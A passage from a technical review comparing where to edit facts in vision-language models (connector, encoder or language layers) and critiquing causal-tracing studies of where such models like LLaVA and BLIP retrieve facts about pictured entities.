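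Chen and colleagues' label "FT-V" is the least clear. They describe it as fine-tuning the visual encoder, but also say they follow the set-up of Cheng and colleagues, whose equivalent baseline changes the Q-Former. LLaVA-1.5 has no Q-Former, so for that model "FT-V" could mean fine-tuning either the encoder or the projector.

The next table gives reliability in percent. The figures from Du and colleagues are for questions with an image, averaged over their three types of edit.

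| Paper | Model | Vision-side part | Vision-side edit | Language edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | BLIP-2 | probably Q-Former | 24.01 | 24.86 |
| | MiniGPT-4 | probably Q-Former | 27.12 | 29.85 |
| | LLaVA-1.5 | encoder or projector | 31.68 | 31.78 |
| Huang and colleagues | BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 99.33 | 99.75 |
| | MiniGPT-4 | Q-Former | 100.0 | 99.60 |
| | LLaVA-1.5 | projector | 99.80 | 99.59 |
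| | Qwen-VL | encoder layer | 100.0 | 97.92 |
| | mPLUG-Owl2 | encoder layer | 97.24 | 99.21 |
| Zeng and colleagues | BLIP-2 | probably Q-Former | 99.68 | 100.0 |
| | MiniGPT-4 | probably Q-Former | 93.39 | 93.39 |
| | LLaVA-NeXT | probably projector | 85.71 | 84.0 |
| Du and colleagues | BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 26.84 | 31.29 |
| | MiniGPT-4 | Q-Former | 37.86 | 41.64 |
| | LLaVA-1.5 | projector | 43.42 | 48.54 |

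The vision-side edit is never more than about five points behind, and it is sometimes ahead. Results differ much more between papers. For BLIP-2, fine-tuning on the vision side was 24% reliable in one paper and over 99% in two others. A gap of a few points between edit sites therefore means little, because the benchmark and training settings can shift the score by 75 points.

The near-ties reported by Chen and colleagues are the weakest evidence, because neither edit seems to have worked. Their own editor alters image representations inside the backbone. They say it essentially lost its ability to edit when they removed the component that carries the correction, yet it still scored 33.79% on LLaVA-1.5. Both fine-tuned versions scored lower. The fine-tuned versions also preserved over 91% of the outputs for unrelated images, while fine-tuning by Cheng and colleagues preserved 3% to 16% in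 the models they tested. Most likely, fine-tuning by Chen and colleagues barely changed the model, and the 32% consists largely of tokens it would have got right anyway.

### Which facts a connector edit can teach

Only Du and colleagues found the connector consistently behind on average, and their results vary with the type of knowledge. Their "visual entity" edits attach a different photo and altered facts, such as a new nationality or club, to a person or thing. "Visual semantic" edits do the same for gestures, actions, traffic signs and similar patterns, for example by changing where play restarts after a referee signals offside. "User-specific" edits add personal information, such as whose toy is in the picture. The table shows reliability on questions with an image, first for the connector and then for the last language layer.

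| Type of edit | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual entity | 27.51 / 35.76 | 33.87 / 41.13 | 38.65 / 49.54 |
| Visual semantic | 35.81 / 30.79 | 46.45 / 44.85 | 51.41 / 48.28 |
| User-specific | 17.19 / 27.33 | 33.25 / 38.94 | 40.21 / 47.80 |

In all three models, editing the connector worked less well than editing the language backbone for entities and personal information, but better for gestures and other visual patterns. Perhaps this is because a gesture's meaning belongs to something visible, whereas the backbone normally retrieves a footballer's club after identifying him. But the connector edits partly tied the new meaning to one particular picture, so the advantage mostly disappeared with a different picture of the same gesture or pattern. LLaVA-1.5 then scored 40.72% after the connector edit and 47.49% after the language edit. MiniGPT-4's connector also fell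 slightly behind, and only BLIP-2's stayed ahead.

Another of their tests uses text-only questions about the edited knowledge. On entity edits in LLaVA-1.5, editing the connector scored 35.72% and editing the language layer scored 53.89%. The connector's score is the same as the unedited model's, because the connector doesn't run without an image. That is also why connector edits have perfect text locality. If a model has stored the wrong city for the Space Needle, an edit to the connector might correct the answer for a photo, but the model will still give the wrong city when the user types the tower's name.

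### Side effects when both edits succeed

Side effects can be compared fairly only if both edits work, because an edit that barely changes the model will score well on locality and badly on everything else. Huang and colleagues' results meet this condition, since every fine-tuned version was at least 97% reliable. In each of the three models whose connectors they edited, they also used the same learning rate and number of steps for the connector as for the last language layer.

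Their locality test for images is harder than MMEdit's because it uses similar questions and pictures that resemble the edited one but show a different entity. It therefore comes closer to checking whether an edit for the Space Needle spoils the answer for the CN Tower. They also measure portability, which is whether the model can use the new answer in a further question. For example, after an edit that makes the model identify a photo as the actor Andre Braugher, it should answer "Chicago" when asked where the person in the picture was born. The table again lists the connector first and the last language layer second, and its portability figures are for questions that need one further fact.

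| Measure | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generality | 96.68 / 99.08 | 84.89 / 98.72 | 99.12 / 99.43 |
| Image generality | 99.13 / 98.95 | 99.19 / 98.10 | 97.55 / 99.31 |
| Text locality | 99.99 / 71.10 | 99.99 / 90.17 | 99.99 / 86.34 |
| Multimodal locality | 5.30 / 19.90 | 20.26 / 35.39 | 18.79 / 29.24 |
| Portability | 27.84 / 17.46 | 37.00 / 28.09 | 53.67 / 32.46 |
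| Portability before editing | 26.72 | 38.36 | 40.38 |

The connector edits damaged answers about similar images more than the language edits did in all three models, by 10 to 15 points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of the ability to tell similar images apart. Du and colleagues, who took their locality questions from the same benchmark, also found more damage from connector edits in all three of their models. Even the language edits changed about two thirds or more of the outputs.

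Connector edits did better on portability, measured by follow-up questions. Fine-tuning the language layer made the models worse at these questions than before the edit, while the connector edits left BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 roughly unchanged and improved LLaVA-1.5 by 13 points. This would be expected if the connector edit led the backbone to process the photo as one of the new entity and recall the facts it already stored about that entity. The last language layer acts after this recall step, so changing it mainly changes which name the model writes. But every edit in VLKEB changes who or what a picture shows, which gives an advantage to editing before the recall step.

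In the two models with an edited encoder layer, the edits were highly reliable on the original photo, but image generality was only 62.28% in Qwen-VL and 82.39% in mPLUG-Owl2, compared with over 95% for the language edits. This is a poor result, because an encoder edit ought to help with new pictures of the same thing. Part of the reason may be the learning rate, which was 20 times the rate for the language layer in the same models. A large change fitted to one photo may not suit another. Portability rose from 44.25% to 74.09% in mPLUG-Owl2 but fell slightly in Qwen-VL, so the two models don't support a general rule about encoder edits.

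Zeng and colleagues also tested other questions about the edited picture, where a connector that doesn't read the question should be at a disadvantage. In one of their examples, the edit corrects the name of a street. The model should then also read the street signs correctly, but its answer about which side of the sign the road is on should stay the same. Their specificity score averages performance on both kinds of question. The vision-side edit scored 16.56% and the language edit 24.21% in BLIP-2, 30.53% and 35.02% in MiniGPT-4, and 19.32% and 21.82% in LLaVA-NeXT. The lower vision-side scores fit the prediction, but the average can't show whether those edits spoiled unrelated answers or failed to change related ones. MEND scored at least 65% in each model, so using a better editor than plain fine-tuning mattered much more than which of the two sites was edited.

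Repeated edits make the connector look worse, at least in models with a Q-Former. Huang and colleagues made ten further edits before testing the first one again. In BLIP-2, reliability fell to 27.99% for the Q-Former and 57.52% for the language layer. In MiniGPT-4, it fell to 45.47% and 74.52%. LLaVA-1.5's projector was more reliable than its language layer after ten further edits (95.55% against 88.58%), but slightly less reliable after 100 (69.58% against 72.27%).

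By contrast, Du and colleagues found that the same projector's reliability fell from 44.5% to 29.79% after ten further edits to visual patterns, while the language layer's fell only from 49.44% to 45.09%. They trained the projector for 30 steps per edit, compared with 10 for Huang and colleagues, so each new edit may have overwritten more of the earlier ones.

### What else differs between the sites

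The editing sites also differ in size. In BLIP-2, the connector (the Q-Former) has 188 million parameters, while one layer of the language backbone has about 79 million. In LLaVA-1.5, the connector (the projector) has about 21 million and a language layer has about 202 million. Fine-tuning was still over 99% reliable at both sites in both models on VLKEB, so size doesn't seem to decide whether it can produce one new answer. Size is also unlikely to explain MEND's low score in BLIP-2, although MEND usually changes a few matrices instead of a whole module.

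Fine-tuning can teach the connector a new answer in 10 or 15 steps, even though it is far from the output. The choice of optimiser helps to explain this. The gradient has to pass back through the whole language backbone and may become very small or very large on the way. But Huang and colleagues and Du and colleagues both used AdamW, which rescales the gradient for each weight, so the size of each step depends mostly on the learning rate and only weakly on the size of the gradient.

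Using equal learning rates doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the same small change to every weight may affect the output much more in one module than in another. A fairer method would tune each site separately until both reach the same reliability, and then compare generality and locality. The comparisons on VLKEB come close to this. The papers also tested only one language layer, always the last or close to it, and editing a middle layer might have quite different side effects.

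### Why MEND may struggle at the connector

None of these differences explains why MEND outperformed fine-tuning by a wide margin in the language module but only slightly in the Q-Former. The way MEND works suggests two possible reasons.

One possible explanation is that the gradients at the connector are harder to interpret. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, δuᵀ, where u is the input to the matrix and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. MEND's auxiliary networks take u and δ and produce new versions of them, which give the weight change. In the last language layer, δ reflects fairly directly how the predicted word differs from the desired one. At the connector, δ has passed back through every layer of the backbone, so it depends on the picture, the question and the answer in a much more complicated way. The networks have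 to learn one rule that turns such gradients into good edits for pictures they haven't seen, and 6,346 training examples may be too few to learn it. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because it can take more steps on the example at hand instead of relying on a general rule.

The other possible reason is that MEND's training includes a locality constraint, which, as Huang and colleagues point out, penalises changes to unrelated outputs. In their experiments, MEND in the language layers kept about 90% of the outputs for similar images in BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, while fine-tuning kept 20% to 35% in the language layer and 5% to 20% in the connector. That constraint is hard to satisfy in a connector, which can't use the question to determine which answers to protect. During training, the auxiliary networks may have learned to make smaller changes, which would protect other images but often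 fail to produce the new answer. Fine-tuning has no such constraint, so it can reach high reliability at the connector by disturbing nearly everything else.

If the second reason is right, training MEND on the connector without the penalty should bring its reliability close to 99%, but multimodal locality should collapse. If the first is right, removing the penalty should make little difference. Huang and colleagues and Du and colleagues applied MEND and KE only to language layers, so their benchmarks can't show which reason is right.

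For hypernetwork editors, there is some evidence that vision-side edits are less reliable, but it comes mainly from a large gap in one model with a Q-Former. MEND is reliable and fairly local in the language layers, which is a good reason to start there when using it. Plain fine-tuning of the connector is about as reliable as fine-tuning the last language layer when the edit changes what the model says a picture shows, and somewhat less reliable when the edit teaches new facts about an entity. The stronger objection to fine-tuning the connector is that it harms answers about other images.

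## Causal tracing of facts about pictured entities

The experiments described so far compared edit sites by changing them and measuring the results. Before editing anything, researchers can also use causal tracing to look for the place where a model retrieves a fact. Basu and colleagues adapted the method to questions about pictures and concluded that LLaVA retrieves facts about pictured entities in the first few layers of the language backbone. But they changed words in the question while keeping the picture the same, which limits what an editor can conclude from their result.

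### Tracing a fact in a text-only model

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where GPT models recall facts. One example prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a model should complete with "Seattle". The method needs three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save its internal activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the tokens that spell "Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
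3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The later layers then carry on from this mixture.

The indirect effect of that activation is the difference between two probabilities:

indirect effect = P_restored("Seattle") − P_corrupted("Seattle")

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports a trace of this prompt in which noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring an activation then raised the probability to 0.401, the indirect effect would be 0.4.

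Meng and colleagues averaged this measure over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the model's state at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs up to 1.6. Restoring the state at the end of the prompt in the last layers also raised the probability, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

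Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer may have too little effect to measure. The number of layers restored together is the window size. With a window of five, the result for layer 10 is the joint effect of restoring layers 8 to 12.

Traces also depend on how researchers corrupt the input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL. Adding noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training, and they recommend swapping words where possible. They also found that restoring a window of layers together gave peaks 1.4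 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time.

A fact may have more than one location in a model even when causal tracing shows a clear peak. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looked for sets of layers sufficient to build up a fact about an entity. In over 80% of cases, in both a LLaMA and a Qwen model, it found an alternative set that also worked.

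### Adding noise to a picture

The obvious way to trace a fact about a picture is to add noise to the picture. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) did this with BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, and released the first causal tracing tool for a vision-language model. BLIP has a question encoder, which receives the image features through cross-attention, and a decoder, which generates a one-word answer. Palit and colleagues corrupted all 577 image embeddings, then restored single activations in the question encoder or the decoder.

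Palit and colleagues used questions about colour, such as the colour of an animal, because BLIP answered 80% of these correctly but only 26% of questions about locations and 3% of counting questions. Across 200 examples, restoration had a large effect only in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the decoder. They suggested that BLIP might not use the image until the end, or that its final layers might override weaker effects from earlier ones. The experiment doesn't bear directly on stored knowledge, because a model can identify a cow's colour from the image without recalling any fact about that cow.

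The noise method failed when Basu and colleagues tried it on LLaVA with factual questions. They added noise to the visual tokens and to the words that refer to the picture, such as "this director". Restoring MLP or attention layers did not recover the answer, even ten layers at a time.

The researchers attribute this to the number of tokens corrupted with noise, which is usually fewer than five in a text-only model but 576 in LLaVA and 729 in multimodal Phi-2, the other model they studied. The last token of a written name can also carry information from the rest of the name, so restoring that one position recovers much of the subject. A photo of the Space Needle has no such position. If an experimenter restores one visual token in LLaVA, the later layers still receive input from the 575 that remain corrupted.

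*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) gives some support for this explanation. It studied conflicts between what a picture shows and what a model would expect from language alone, such as an object in an unusual colour. Across nine models, replacing the activations at the last token left 90% to 98% of the outputs unchanged. Replacing them at every token switched 60% to 84% of the outputs from the visual answer to the expected one. The experiment didn't involve facts about named entities, but it shows that a change at one position may have little effect when the evidence comes from an image.

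### Replacing "this building" with "Taj Mahal"

Basu and colleagues therefore left the picture intact and changed the question so that the model could answer it without the picture. They call the words that refer to the pictured entity the visual constraint, because the answer has to be true of that entity. In the Space Needle example, the procedure works as follows.

1. **Clean run.** The model receives the photo and the question "Which city is this building located in?" The researchers record the probability of "Seattle" and save the activations.
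2. **Corrupted run.** The photo stays the same, but "Taj Mahal" replaces "this building". The model can now answer from the text, and the right answer is Agra, so the probability of "Seattle" should be low.
3. **Restored run.** The model receives the Taj Mahal question again, but the researchers copy in the output of one MLP or attention layer from the clean run, at one token position. They repeat this for every layer and position, or for a window of neighbouring layers.

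The indirect effect has the same formula as in the text-only method. Suppose the probability is 0.80 in the clean run and 0.02 in the corrupted run. If copying in the output of layer 3 at the word "building" raises it to 0.50, that layer has an indirect effect of 0.48 at that position. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

Basu and colleagues built VQA-Constraints, a test set they describe as containing 9,700 questions about natural images. About 5,000 come from OK-VQA, 1,500 ask for a film by a pictured director, and 1,200 are rewritten versions of text-only questions that Meng and colleagues had used. These three parts add up to only about 7,700. GPT-4 marked the constraint in most of the questions, and the team checked its annotations. Some questions don't concern a named entity. For example, "What flavor is this pastry?", from the OK-VQA part, requires general knowledge about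 pastries rather than a fact about one famous object.

### What the traces showed

In LLaVA-7B, the MLP outputs with large indirect effects were in layers 1 to 4 of the language backbone, at the words of the visual constraint. The early attention layers also had an effect, though a weaker one when Basu and colleagues restored a single layer. Multimodal Phi-2 showed a similar pattern. They also traced text-only versions of the same questions in Vicuna-7B, the language model on which LLaVA is built, and found that the important MLPs were in layers 4 to 7. The text-only trace needed a window of at least five layers, while one layer was enough in LLaVA. They took this as a sign that LLaVA uses earlier and fewer layers to retrieve facts when the question concerns a picture.

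The two ranges are closer than they look. If a layer number marks the middle of its window, a result for layers 4 to 7 with a window of five covers layers 2 to 9. Both models have 32 layers, so even the text-only result lies mostly in the first quarter of the network. The difference in window size is harder to dismiss, because single layers had clear effects in one model but not in the other.

Some questions add a second constraint in words, as in "Name a movie directed by this director in 2006?" Basu and colleagues traced 650 of these questions at the textual constraint, which in this example is the year. They found effects in both early and middle layers, but only when they restored at least six layers together. They concluded that satisfying two constraints draws on more of the model's stored knowledge. Some of the contrast with single-constraint questions may instead reflect the kind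 of word traced, since the early-layer effects for those questions were found at different words ("this director").

To find out how the image information reaches the early layers, they used a measure of attention. In one layer, the contribution of token j to token i is

a_ij = Σ_h A_ij^h (x_j W_V^h) W_O^h

where x_j is the vector at token j, A_ij^h is the weight that attention head h gives to j when it updates i, and W_V^h and W_O^h are that head's value and output matrices. The result is the vector that token j adds to token i. This measure describes an ordinary run of the model. It doesn't involve changing anything, so it is weaker evidence of cause than a restoration.

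In LLaVA, the largest contributions from the image to the constraint words came in the first attention layer, mainly from visual tokens 540 to 576. Basu and colleagues suggest that these tokens summarise the image information relevant to the question. But LLaVA's vision encoder doesn't receive the question, the projector processes each patch separately, and at the first attention layer the visual tokens haven't yet exchanged information inside the backbone. So if these tokens do hold a summary, it must come from the vision encoder and be the same for every question about the image.

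Another possible explanation is that attention favours tokens 540 to 576 because of their position, whatever they contain. They are the visual tokens nearest to the question. If the tokens follow the patch grid row by row from the top, they also cover about the bottom row and a half of the picture. Reordering the visual tokens would help to decide between the two explanations.

Information seems to travel from the constraint words to the last token of the question mainly through attention in layers 16 and 17, where the contributions were largest. This leaves a gap of more than ten layers between the MLPs that supposedly retrieve the fact and the attention that passes it on, which Basu and colleagues call counter-intuitive. The attention contributions were also larger when LLaVA answered correctly. Basu and colleagues used them to predict whether an answer would be right, with an AUROC of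 0.63 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model's confidence in its answer was a better predictor, at 0.76.

### What a change of words can reveal

The following objections are inferences from the experiment's design, and Basu and colleagues did not test them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the principle behind them, which is that restoring activations can only reveal how a model handles the difference between the clean and corrupted inputs. If one prompt asks about Angela Merkel and the other about Joe Biden, the method can find components that deal with the person, but it will miss any component that does the same thing for both, such as one that registers that the answer should be a country.

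In the Space Needle experiment, the two inputs are identical except that one has "this building" where the other has "Taj Mahal". LLaVA places the image before the question, and each position in its backbone can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The table shows the consequences for each part of the model.

| Place | Clean and corrupted runs | Possible effect of restoring it |
|---|---|---|
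| Vision encoder and connector | Identical | None |
| Visual tokens, in every layer of the backbone | Identical | None |
| "Which city is" | Identical | None |
| "this building" / "Taj Mahal" | Different from the start | Can be large |
| Later words and the last token | Different once attention has copied from the replaced words | Can be large |

The first row means the experiment can't test whether the vision encoder or the connector stores facts. Both receive the same photo and produce the same output in both runs, so copying their activations from one run to the other changes nothing, however many facts they store. The result is therefore not evidence against editing either of them.

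The second row is easier to overlook because the visual tokens do pass through the language backbone. Basu and colleagues restored activations at every position, including all 576 visual ones. But the visual positions come before the replaced words, so the replacement can't affect them and the indirect effect there must be zero in every layer. The backbone may do a lot of computation at these positions to identify the tower, and this method would detect none of it.

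The early effect at the replaced words is also ambiguous. Restoring the embeddings of those words before the first layer turns "Taj Mahal" back into "this building", so the model repeats the clean run exactly and the indirect effect is as large as it can be. This doesn't show that the embedding of "building" contains the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. A restoration two or three layers later may partly do the same thing by restoring the information that the question is about the picture, which later layers can then use to identify the tower and recall its city. A large effect in layer 2 is therefore compatible with the model retrieving the fact in layer 20.

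The undoing can only be partial, and some trace of "Taj Mahal" remains, because Basu and colleagues copied the output of a layer's MLP or attention and not the whole state at that position. But early MLP outputs may depend heavily on the input word. Zhang and Nanda note that restoring the first three layers of GPT-2 has a large effect whatever the task, because the first MLP strongly influences the output, so they leave those layers out of their interpretation. LLaVA's backbone is a different model and may behave differently, but its supposed retrieval site lies in almost the same layers.

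The comparison with Vicuna is the best reply to this objection. If early effects came only from undoing the damage, they should also have appeared in the text-only model, but restoring a single early layer had no clear effect there. However, the text-only questions contain names, and the model often has to combine several tokens to recognise a name. Restoring "Needle" while "Space" remains damaged may not be enough. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an AND circuit, in which restoring only one of two necessary parts has no effect. "This building" consists of two common words, and the second alone may be enough to point the model back to the picture. The two traces could therefore differ because of the words, even if the model recalls the fact in the same layers.

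A useful text-only control would be to give Vicuna the passage "The photo shows the Space Needle. Which city is this building located in?" and then replace "this building" with "Taj Mahal". The question would be worded as in the LLaVA experiment, but without an image. If layers 1 to 4 again had the largest effects, the early peak would probably come from the replacement. If the peak moved to later layers, this would support the conclusion of Basu and colleagues that pictures change where the model retrieves facts.

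Restoration also shows only that an activation is sufficient to recover an answer, not that it is necessary. To test whether the early layers are necessary, an experimenter would copy activations from the Taj Mahal question into the clean run and check whether "Seattle" disappears. This reverse test would have the same limitation at the visual tokens.

As further evidence, Basu and colleagues cite their editor, MultEdit, which corrects answers by changing an early MLP layer. This shows that an edit there can work, but the fact need not have been stored there beforehand.

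### Changing the picture instead

To trace the pictured entity itself, an experimenter has to change the image and keep the question the same. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) did this without noise, using pairs of real images that differ mainly in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The model chose between two answers named in the question, and the researchers copied activations from the run with the right picture into the run with the wrong one. In a second experiment, they kept the picture and replaced the answer options in the question.

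The researchers tested BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B on objects and actions, on the states of things (such as a modern building) and on facial expressions. In both models, they found important MLPs in the middle layers when they swapped the image, but in the early to middle layers when they swapped the words, even on the same kind of question. One would expect this shift if part of the early effect in LLaVA came from replacing "this building". The questions were about visible properties, though, so the experiment doesn't settle where the model recalls a city.

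Golovanevsky and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the earlier BLIP trace. When they added Gaussian noise to the image, only the last MLP layer stood out, much as Palit and colleagues had found, but when they used pairs of real images, the middle layers mattered. The late location was therefore probably a product of the noise rather than BLIP itself. In LLaVA, they found that a few patches carrying little useful information dominate attention from text to image, which is another reason to interpret the large contributions from tokens 540 to 576 cautiously.

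Noise can work on LLaVA-type models if the researchers restore many tokens together. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, added noise to whole images and restored one group of tokens at a time, for example all the visual tokens that cover a certain object. They used 500 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat whether an object was present. For each group and layer, they measured the share of the lost probability of "yes" that came back:

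recovery rate = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

Attention at the last token had an especially strong effect in the middle layers, and its weight on the relevant visual and text tokens rose sharply around layer 15. The MLPs seemed to matter first at the object's visual tokens in early layers, then at the word for the object in middle layers, and finally at the last token in late layers. Answering "Is there a dog in the image?" requires no stored fact about a particular dog, so these stages describe perception only. Still, the jump around layer 15 is close to layers 16 and 17, where Basu and colleagues saw information move to the last token. Experiments that changed the image support this part of their account.

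Cohen and colleagues changed the identity of a pictured entity directly. They showed LLaVA-1.5-7B pictures of two entities it could name and asked it to identify the subject of each. At a chosen layer, they replaced all the visual-token states from one picture with those from the other. If they replace the states at an early layer, the model should name the new entity. If they do so after the identity has reached the question words and the last token, the model should still name the original.

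Up to layer 14, the model named the new entity every time, even when the switch was from the basketball player LeBron James to the Spotify logo. At layer 20, its answers shifted abruptly toward the original entity, which it named reliably after layer 25. In two related models with a different language backbone, the shift came at about layers 17 and 24.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the words "this building" lead to the Space Needle's stored city by layer 4, since any information about the picture at the text positions by that depth can still be overridden ten layers later. The experiment doesn't quite rule the idea out, because the model had to name the entity rather than give a fact about it, and an earlier answer may have been present even if later information overrode it. Cohen and colleagues left open the possibility that the model identifies an entity and retrieves facts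 about it in parallel, but Venhoff and colleagues argue that LLaVA-style models can't properly use the backbone's early recall layers for pictured entities.

It is also uncertain whether information from the image passes through the question words. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced three models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and the more recent Qwen3-VL-4B. For questions about relations, information went from the image to the question words and then to the last token, but for recognition tasks the question words played no such intermediate role. A question about the Space Needle's city involves recognition followed by recall, so it isn't clear which pattern applies. If the tower's identity goes straight to the last token, an edit keyed to the words "this building" would miss the place where the model combines the identity with the question.

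None of these image-based experiments tests recall of a stored fact while swapping one named entity for another. In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025), Lin, Basu and colleagues describe causal tracing of multimodal models as still relatively limited. The missing experiment would pair the question "Which city is this building in?" with a photo of the Space Needle in one run and the CN Tower in the other. Restoring groups of visual tokens layer by layer would show up to which layer the answer depends on them. Restoring the MLP outputs at the text positions would show where the answer changes from "Toronto" to "Seattle" once the building's identity has reached those positions.

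### Tracing inside the vision encoder

Changing the image also lets researchers trace the vision encoder, which they can't do by replacing words. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) gave CLIP an image and a short description, such as "the lady with the blue shirt", and measured how well the two matched. They then damaged the image, restored the activation of one patch in one layer of the encoder, and measured how much of the match came back.

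Across 100 examples, the correlation between a patch's effect and its overlap with the described object was only 0.062. In six larger vision-language models, including LLaVA-1.5 and a Qwen model, the correlations ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09, whether the researchers damaged the images by blurring them or with a diffusion process. Kumar S and colleagues conclude that a patch can have a large effect without lying on the described object.

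Their measure of overlap may exaggerate the mismatch. It divides the area shared by the patch and the box around the object by the total area the two cover, so a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. They cite a patch that recovered 72% of the match with an overlap of "only" 0.049, but that patch could lie entirely inside the object's box. Other influential patches had no overlap, so the mismatch is partly real. Reporting the share of each patch that lies inside the box would have been clearer.

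Tracing the encoder can show which activations carry the information that the answer depends on, but even a perfect trace can't by itself show that the encoder's weights store the fact. If an experimenter damages the photo and then restores all of the encoder's output, the connector and the backbone receive exactly what they received in the clean run, so the model always answers "Seattle" again. This would happen even if the encoder held no information about cities and passed on only the shape of the tower.

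## When the model recognises the entity too late

If someone types "Which city is the Space Needle in?", the language backbone has the tower's name from its first layer. Given a photo and the question "Which city is this building in?", it first has to identify the building, and by then the layers that could have supplied the city may already have run. Venhoff and colleagues argue that this delay is why many vision-language models can recall a fact when given an entity's name but not when given its picture. If so, an edit could change the model's answer to typed questions but leave the old answer in place for photos.

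### Two steps in one pass

A transformer runs its layers once, in a fixed order, for each token it writes, and every layer has its own weights. A fact stored in the MLP of layer 5 can therefore help only if the state that reaches layer 5 already identifies the entity. If the identity emerges at layer 20, the fact has to come from layer 20 or later. In text-only models, the MLPs that add facts about a subject act at the tokens of its name, in roughly the first third of the network. (Meng and colleagues call this site the middle of the model, while Venhoff and colleagues call it early.)

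The idea that a model can resolve an entity too late comes from work on text. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must identify the performer as John Lennon before it can recall Yoko Ono. In the 32-layer LLaMA 2 7B, on prompts it completed correctly, John Lennon first became readable at the word "Imagine" around layer 9 on average, and Yoko Ono at the last token around layer 16. For prompts the model got wrong, they tried back-patching, which copies a state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and reruns the model from there, so that the late result can pass through the early layers. Some choice of layers produced the right answer in up to 66% of the wrong cases, which is a best case because they could pick the best pair of layers for each prompt.

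Questions about pictures have a similar structure, and the model sometimes seems to complete only the first step. When Cohen and colleagues asked for the spouse, parent or child of a pictured person, models often named the pictured person instead. The researchers suspect that by the time the identity reached the later token positions, too few layers remained to use it.

### Fourteen models, with names and with pictures

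To measure the problem, Venhoff and colleagues took images from a Wikipedia-based collection and had GPT-4.1 write 15,000 factual questions that don't name the entity. They first asked each vision-language model to name the entity in the picture and discarded the question if the name was wrong. The vision-language model then answered from the picture, while its original language model answered the same question from the name. They repeated this until each pair had 1,000 valid questions. Native models have no separate backbone, so their two scores appear to come from one model. The last two columns show results for prompts that asked for some written reasoning first.

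| Model | Type | Name, % | Picture, % | Name with reasoning, % | Picture with reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | connector | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | connector | 41 | 24 | 45 | 30 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | connector | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | connector | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | connector | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Pixtral-12B | connector | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
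| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | connector | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | connector | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | cross-attention | 36 | 31 | 42 | 40 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | native | 75 | 71 | 79 | 77 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | native | 66 | 63 | 70 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | native | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |
| Gemma-3-27B | native | 46 | 46 | 53 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | native | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |

Without written reasoning, 11 of the 14 models recalled fewer facts from pictures than from names. The LLaVA models lost the most, with LLaVA-1.5-7B falling from 30% to 19%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell by only two points, which could be chance on 1,000 questions, and Gemma-3-12B didn't fall at all. Size alone doesn't remove the problem, since the 124-billion-parameter Pixtral-Large lost 12 points. Each model answered only questions about entities it had named correctly, so the rows are easier to interpret than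 the columns.

One weakness is that the two scores for a LLaVA model come from different weights. LLaVA's training changes the backbone, so LLaVA may have forgotten some facts that the original language model still has. Venhoff and colleagues also compare LLaVA-1.5-7B with Llama-2-7B-chat, although LLaVA's backbone started as Vicuna, another descendant of Llama 2. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Cohen and colleagues put both kinds of question to LLaVA-1.5-7B itself and found an even larger gap, of nearly 18 points. They found a gap of 12 points for the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6.

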